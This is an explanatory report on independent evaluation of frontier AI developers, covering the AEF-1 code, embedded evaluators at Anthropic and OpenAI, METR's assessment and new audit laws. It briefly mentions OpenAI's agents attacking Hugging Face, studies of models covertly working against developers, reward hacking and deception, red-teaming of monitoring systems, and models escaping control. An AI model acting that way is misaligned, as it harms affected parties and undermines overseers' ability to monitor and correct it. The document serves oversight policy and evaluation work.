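AEF-1 has some features of a professional code. Practitioners wrote it, it sets duties that a developer might find inconvenient, and an evaluator can cite it when a developer asks for control over the conclusions. But a profession that regulates itself also decides who has broken the rules and acts on violations. AEF-1 falls short of that for now. The Forum's members, a small group, defined what counts as an independent evaluation, and each evaluator reports on whether its own work meets that definition.

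The definition could also exclude people, even if nobody intends it to. A university researcher with an ordinary account is a third party in the strict sense, but could look weak on access compared with SecureBio. If regulators or insurers accepted only evaluations that follow AEF-1, organisations with good relations with developers would find it easiest to qualify. In Larson's terms, that would be a step towards market closure. This has not happened, and an evaluator can at least state that its access was limited, as SecureBio does.

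Several proposals would move the decision to someone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies themselves or by testers they select. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropy as unpredictable and too small, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund set up by their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any single developer, but they could all still depend on the developers as a group unless someone else chose who received the money. The European Union's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's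 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A clearinghouse would fill the biggest gap in AEF-1, because it could withdraw accreditation and money from an evaluator that hid a conflict of interest. Its staff would need to be able to tell a thorough evaluation of a frontier model from a superficial one, and most people with that skill have worked for a developer, one of the Forum's members or a charity that funds those members. The clearinghouse would therefore need its own conflict policy, with questions about past jobs, pending offers and donors' shares, and someone without such ties to check the answers.

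## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators set rules for themselves in AEF-1, but only a developer can decide how much of its work to show them. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers promised to show evaluators far more. By late November Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced which organisations they would let in, and METR had finished an assessment of Anthropic.

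### The promises of September

In a passage that Gyges quotes from the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared this to banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

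On 12 September, Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By then, details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shaken the field. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for AI companies to take in outside evaluators.

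Anthropic and OpenAI made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor for two weeks and showing them a few documents, without treating them like an employee.

### The Forum's five conditions

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on what the promises should mean in practice. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They set five minimum conditions:

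1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make a payment depend on the findings.
2. **Several evaluators.** Each developer admits organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
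3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under, and can speak freely to the developer's board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions by suing them, and their funding continues if they reach such conclusions.
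5. **Employee-level access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk candidly to staff one to one.

Some of the signatories work for organisations that stood to gain access to the developers, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce. This may help explain why most of the conditions concern what developers owe evaluators, though it doesn't make the conditions unreasonable. The signatories want such conditions enforced, but they do not say who should act against an evaluator that hides a conflict of interest or does careless work.

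The fourth condition protects an evaluator who reports that a developer skipped a safety test, but not the engineer who told the evaluator about it. The fifth condition depends on such conversations, but an engineer who risks dismissal is unlikely to be candid. An evaluator can withhold the engineer's name, but this offers little protection if only four people knew about the skipped test.

The signatories also wanted this access to supplement other outside research, not replace it. Otherwise, a developer could cite the six evaluators in its office as a reason to refuse a university researcher who asks to test its models.

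### Who came in

Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. This includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and testing their safeguards.

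Accenture seems to fail the first of the Forum's conditions. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay it directly. Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, so a report that made Claude look dangerous could make some of its projects harder to sell. However, it is too big to depend on one contract, and it knows how businesses use these systems day to day, which few research laboratories do. Anthropic said in the same announcement that a shared pool or a government would be a better source of money, but that neither arrangement existed yet.

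Spending by Anthropic and Accenture could affect who trains the next evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. METR, among the best-funded non-profit evaluators, says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. If the spending goes as planned, many people could learn the job at a consulting firm and keep its habits when they leave.

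On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they have close to the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This is almost exactly what the Forum's fifth condition calls for. Boero (2026) adds in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's conclusions. SecureBio was also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

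OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Most of what follows comes from the company's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. OpenAI calls the outsiders "assessors" and gave each of the four organisations a different subject:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
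- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring.
- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a good score without properly doing the task.
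- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Goodfire fits awkwardly in this list because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire presumably values its independence if it refused such an offer, but it is still acting as a consultant when it helps OpenAI debug its training.

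METR had already worked inside both developers. One of its employees spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR published the results in March. Another later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Microsoft's red team could attack Phi-3 again after each repair because it was in-house. One of the better reasons to give outsiders continuing access is that they could do the same.

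### The terms compared

Transluce describes its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these and some of Apollo's terms with the Forum's conditions and the arrangements at Anthropic. "Not stated" means that the letter or Transluce's announcement contains no such term.

| | Forum's letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Not stated | "Ongoing" in Amodei's pledge; METR's first full assessment took eleven weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027; four months for Apollo |
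| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | For METR, close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | For Transluce, a handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of past runs |
| Who sets the scope | Evaluators choose reasonable methods without fear of retaliation | Anthropic dropped one planned check during METR's assessment | Each assessor has an agreed subject; Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides |
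| Payment | None that depends on findings; funding that survives bad news | METR took free tokens but no money; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes no money; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators disclose and reduce them | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can screen them for conflicts |
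| Waiting period before joining the developer | Not stated | METR disclosed a job offer to one of its team | Not stated |
| Right to publish | Full editorial control | No veto over METR's conclusions | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for critical interests | Any non-public information in METR's November assessment | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
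| Disputes | Direct communication with the board | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether its findings depended on it | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Anthropic's access terms for METR come much closer to the letter than OpenAI's terms for Transluce do. OpenAI's terms are unusually specific about disputes. The committee that hears Transluce's complaints will also receive its unredacted report, so at least some people with authority over the company will read the findings that the public can't, though the public has to trust them to act on those findings.

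OpenAI approves the evaluator's staff individually, so it has a say in who does the work as well as what they see. A developer has good reason to keep out a thief or a competitor's spy, but it could use the same power to turn away a tester with a record of awkward findings. Transluce has promised to disclose which requests for access OpenAI declines. It has not promised to disclose when OpenAI rejects staff, though it could easily do so without naming anyone.

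A one-year waiting period before evaluators could join the company they evaluated would address the conflict that Bak-Coleman found in METR's disclosures. The team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic got an offer and turned it down. METR sensibly had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But evaluators who spend months in a developer's office will get to know its hiring managers, who will learn which evaluators are good. The waiting period would make job offers less tempting. Some talented people would refuse to work under it, and evaluation organizations already struggle to match developers' pay, so they might have to compensate staff for the restriction.

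### How much an employee sees

Transluce, which is taking part in OpenAI's pilot, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is the clearest evidence that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce still expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, including models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

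Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing", and criticised the lack of access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another.

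The approved list probably matters more than Slack. Evaluators can only ask for documents they know or suspect exist, and the employees most likely to mention an embarrassing one may not be the ones the company would put forward. If OpenAI were involved, it would also learn who had made contact. That might silence an employee with a complaint about their manager, though it wouldn't bother one who only wants to ask a question.

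Apollo cannot publish what approved OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. This stops an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI said the first assessments would concentrate on models during training and internal use. But Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that a released model was honest and an internal one was not, the board's committee would see both results, but the public would see only the first.

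OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive models and tools.

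The lack of standards is only a partial excuse. Anthropic had also cited it in September but still gave METR broader access a month later, and the Forum had published its conditions two months before OpenAI announced its pilot. Security is a stronger defence. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a developer can reasonably hesitate to let several small organisations read its entire staff's messages.

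Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily, but he thinks the terms plainly do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had promised on 12 September. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The assessments planned for early 2027 will give a better indication of whether OpenAI is building up to the original promise or has dropped it. Transluce was due to start only in early December, and its six weeks include Christmas and New Year.

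### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so their assessment began before Amodei's pledge and was nearly over when Anthropic announced their employee-like access. About two and a half people worked on it full-time, which is roughly half a year's work for one person.

They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of AI. If models do more of the research behind their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. This was an evaluation of a company's progress, not red-teaming, since nobody attacked a system. Ordinary red-teaming could not have answered the question because the evidence was in staff records, internal forecasts and what employees knew.

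METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal test results, computing budgets, staff numbers, surveys and AI usage figures. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. At that speed, a year brings about as much progress as two years did before. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number:

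| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to do well on tests than other companies'. The conclusion depends considerably on which explanation is right. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, and METR is unsure how well they represent more open-ended work.

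METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

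METR also reviewed Anthropic's public statements on the same subject from August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a doubling. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

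The public wording was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed how close the figure was, and only someone who had seen both versions could point this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

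METR may not have needed a desk at Anthropic to make that finding, since it could have read the private report elsewhere. Its review of an earlier risk report, from February, shows how much an outsider can do with some extra documents. METR (2026) found that a staff survey used as evidence had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. The interviews and internal data used in the later assessment would have been harder to get from outside.

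Midway through that assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The reason may have been ordinary, such as a lack of time, but the check would have tested a claim that developers often make about their priorities. The decision also lends some support to Gyges, who had warned in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, a power that banks do not have over their supervisors.

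### What readers can check

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which the American think tank Brookings published six days after the Forum's letter, examines how to make sure that the promised access produces useful results. The title's distinction between access and evidence applies closely to METR's assessment. Readers know that METR's staff had desks at Anthropic, spoke to fifteen people and looked at confidential numbers, but none of this shows that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast. The numbers might show it, but Anthropic removed many of them.

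Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to give its broadest conclusions about risk, but wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern in an assessment prompted by the fear that AI is moving too fast. The redactions would also protect commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

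METR handled this about as well as it could. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. But nobody outside the agreement can give a second opinion on the redacted material. A second opinion would be most useful in a case like this, because METR said that much of the material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

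Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face may evaluate Anthropic in the future, but her point still holds, because someone with full access and little understanding of the index might have reported 1.9 without discovering that the answer fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included.

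Access lets evaluators find things that no public test would reveal, and METR published some that Anthropic might not have. The best example is METR's criticism of the August report. The headline estimate is a less clear test of independence, because a finding that a company is improving its models twice as fast may worry the public but please the company's investors. NPR reports that the estimate led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI.

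The Forum's second condition suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic could show the redacted evidence to another evaluator with different donors and no share in the first report, and let it publish whether it agrees. The second evaluator would need to reach its own estimate before seeing METR's; otherwise it might just confirm a respected colleague's figure. This would take some of Anthropic's staff time and reveal nothing new to competitors. It would work less well if both evaluators came from the same small circle of friends and former colleagues.

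Developers could also agree to release redacted evidence later. An estimate of progress in algorithms may be valuable to a competitor in November 2026 but nearly worthless two years later, once developers are using other methods. If outsiders would eventually see the numbers, METR would have a stronger reason to interpret them carefully, and Anthropic would have a stronger reason to redact only what it could later defend redacting.

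## Laws that require outside testing and define who may do it

METR worked at Anthropic by invitation, but from 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate large developers' safety work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

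The two earlier laws don't require audits. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. It originally included an audit requirement, but legislators dropped it after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

### What the Illinois auditor checks

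The main rules are in Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with Section 10, which includes following the developer's own published safety framework |
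| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results |
| Qualifications | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit |
| Penalties for the developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; only the state's attorney general can sue |

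The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and does not have to attack any system. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders red-team every new model, the auditor checks that this happened. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", but the Act's wording is narrower, so a developer with a poor safety plan can pass by following it.

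The Act also gives developers a reason to promise little, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. A promise of four weeks' outside testing creates a legal risk that a promise to consider outside testing does not. NYU Stern found that several developers already write this way, and it quotes one commitment that no auditor could meaningfully check: "we may also solicit external expert input". Public embarrassment may discourage the vaguest frameworks, since anyone can compare them, but nobody can reject one for being too weak.

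The range of harms is narrow too. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The definition excludes a chatbot that makes thousands of lonely people worse off, one at a time, and a model that gives worse advice to people who write in dialect.

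The auditor only has to check compliance with Section 10 of the Act, not with the rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers in Sections 15 and 20. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that had hidden an incident, unless hiding it also broke the developer's framework.

### The first year

A developer that already meets the thresholds would go through roughly these steps:

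1. **Register, from January 2027.** The developer files a statement naming its main owners and contacts with the state's emergency management agency, and pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.
2. **Prepare, during 2027.** Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) advises developers to keep consistent records of safety tests, risk assessments and incidents. The law firm also tells them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential.
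3. **Publish a framework and hire an auditor, from 1 January 2028.** Both duties begin on the same day, so an auditor hired in the first week would have almost no conduct to examine under the new rules.
4. **Open the records.** The auditor gets everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies.
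5. **Check what happened.** Suppose the framework promises that biologists from outside the company will test each model before release. The auditor could list the year's releases, find the biologists' report on each, compare the dates, and ask the executive who approved the launch whether they had read it.
6. **Report.** The auditor states whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, assesses its internal controls, and lists the audit staff and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs.
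7. **Publish.** The developer removes trade secrets and other protected information, explains the redactions as far as it safely can, and posts the report with a summary.

The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the 30-day period for publishing the report starts only when the developer receives it. A company that hired its auditor in December 2028 could apparently publish its first report well into 2029.

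Cooley writes that the state also receives the audit report, but the Illinois Act gives the agency and the attorney general a redacted copy, and the report is still redacted if they request access to it. They could therefore learn less about a developer than the OpenAI Foundation committee that is due to read Transluce's unredacted findings. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, which would at least preserve it for a later court case.

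### An audit before there are auditors

In their newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out that the state has no licence, certificate or registry for these auditors, and no board to discipline them. They write that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". They run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain if such a profession emerged, but their reading of the text is correct. The Act sets penalties for developers but none for an auditor who signs a careless report.

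The Act also leaves several of its main terms undefined. In accountancy, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established body of rules for examining accounts. AI safety has no equivalent, and the drafts from NIST and ISO/IEC mostly cover testing systems rather than checking a company's compliance. The Act does not specify how an auditor demonstrates competence, how large a lapse substantial compliance allows, or who decides which documents an auditor reasonably needs.

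"Financial interest" is the term most likely to cause trouble. If it means only shares and loans, Accenture could probably audit Anthropic despite being the largest user of its programming tool. If it also covers ordinary business, few large consulting firms would qualify. METR's free tokens raise the same question on a smaller scale. Malackowski and Malackowski think the Act rules out laboratories that have research relationships with developers, but it does not mention such relationships. It also does not mention former employees, job offers or donors who own shares in a developer. It therefore leaves most of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, although the auditor must report the conflicts of everyone on the team.

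The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform, and can hire a more lenient firm for next year's audit.

Accounting firms seem likely to get much of the work. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, told WIRED that people broadly expected developers to use the Big Four (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, 2026). He thought developers might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The competence rule is easier for the large firms to meet because they can satisfy part of it by contracting with experts. A red-teamer would then supply evidence and an accountant would sign the report. techUK's plans could produce the same division of labour in Britain.

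Technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, argued that the audits were premature without certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern replies that 2028 leaves time to develop these, and that checking whether a company kept its own promises doesn't require a standard for how safe a model should be. Both replies are reasonable, but the first assumes that the auditors who emerge to meet demand will be good, which they may not be, and the second relies on the audit's narrow scope. NYU Stern suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which would help and would not need a new law.

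### California's register

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI, although the state's SB 53 still doesn't require an audit. One of them, AB 1405, requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on the register, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

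Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. None of the credentials or codes described so far gives a public authority these powers over AI testers. An auditor removed from the register can no longer legally do the work, whereas a firm that CREST expels can still look for clients who don't mind the expulsion.

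California's conflict-of-interest rules are also stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not seek or negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in the audit, and must turn down the work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The METR team member's job talks with Anthropic would have violated these rules in an audit covered by the California law.

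Like a licence, the register reserves work for people on a list. But almost anyone may be able to join, because the summary mentions only a fee and information that applicants must supply, with no exam or minimum experience. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to this during the bill's passage, telling legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". Auditors must print their registration number on their advertisements, and buyers may take it as proof of skill.

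The other law, SB 813, is supposed to supply the missing standards. The same agency will bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The Business Software Alliance, quoted in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), complained that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still unfinished. OpenAI supported both laws.

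### Europe's outside evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring red-teaming. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such a risk. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test these models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

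A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

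The first exemption avoids repeating tests unnecessarily, although the developer makes the comparison. The second is harder to defend over the long run. Few organisations can test for biological risks, so some developers will search in good faith and find no one, but a developer could also fail to find anyone because it offers a low fee and little access. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, would have to look at the terms of the offer to tell the difference.

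The code calls for evaluators who know the risk they are testing for, have experience testing models, and keep confidential material secure. It has no exam or register for them, so the developer is the first to judge who qualifies. The AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, which suggests that officials don't consider the matter settled.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not for breaking the code, but a developer that ignores the code has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

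The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine. Unlike the Illinois and California laws, this takes the choice of tester away from the developer.

### Testing by the federal government

In the United States, federal employees do some testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to major new models before and after their release. The institute later became a centre whose name now includes "super intelligence". In the White House accord, developers also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

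A government tester doesn't rely on developers for contracts, and it may have classified information about weapons that is unavailable to private firms. But it needs the developer's cooperation and the support of whoever is in office. The centre has been told to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, so it leaves most other harms to others.

Congress may also decide how long the state laws last. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that President Trump ordered his attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", but that by June the White House had given no sign of suing a state. That month two members of the House released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the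 bill would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. That could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one is finished.

In September, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to create federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts in model safety, and to let states keep their powers (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026)). Germer welcomes another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events (*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026)). The imaginary executive in Illinois can claim to have read the biologists' report, but auditors would need a dated record to tell whether that was before or after the launch.

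### Licensed verifiers or a public overseer

Virginia is considering a full licence for independent verifiers. HB 797, passed in 2026, directs a state commission to study how an agency could license them, and legislators could have a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois and California bills, compares verifiers to the accounting firms that stake their reputations on a client's accounts.

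*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed an earlier and more ambitious version of this idea. Governments would set the results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of these regulators. Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Competition would push them to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety.

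Private regulators would also compete for the companies they regulate, and a developer that can choose its regulator may look for a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government check results and withdraw licences from regulators that fall short. That works where results are visible. But if a regulator approves a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, years may pass without an attack, and the government would not know whether the regulator had been careful or lucky.

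A public body that oversees auditors could examine their work instead of waiting for results. It could reopen a sample of finished audits, repeat some of the tests and compare the auditor's conclusion with the evidence, much as American regulators inspect company auditors' files. It could also assign auditors and set their fees. One version of a California bill would have created a similar body, a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

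Like the proposed clearinghouse, a public overseer would struggle to find experts without ties to developers, and it would probably pay less. Its list of harms could change after an election, as NIST's has. AEI, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. An overseer could address that concern by checking how well auditors supported their conclusions instead of prescribing which attacks to run.

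Malackowski and Malackowski use the history of UL to support the case for a profession. An insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became UL in 1894, because electrical equipment was burning down buildings while manufacturers insisted it was safe. In their account, a profession forms after someone works out how to measure a danger. If that is right, a licence would make most sense for tests such as those for agent hijacking, which people can already repeat and score. It would be premature to license people to judge whether a chatbot makes users dependent, because the way to measure that has yet to be worked out.

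### Who would write the qualification?

A licence gives an occupation more control over entry than anything else in Wilensky's sequence. Once a law reserves a task for licence holders, the state will punish anyone else who does it, however skilled they are. The occupation no longer has to persuade buyers to achieve what Larson calls closure. Whoever writes the qualification decides which kinds of knowledge count, and the people it excludes can't legally do the work that might prove the decision wrong.

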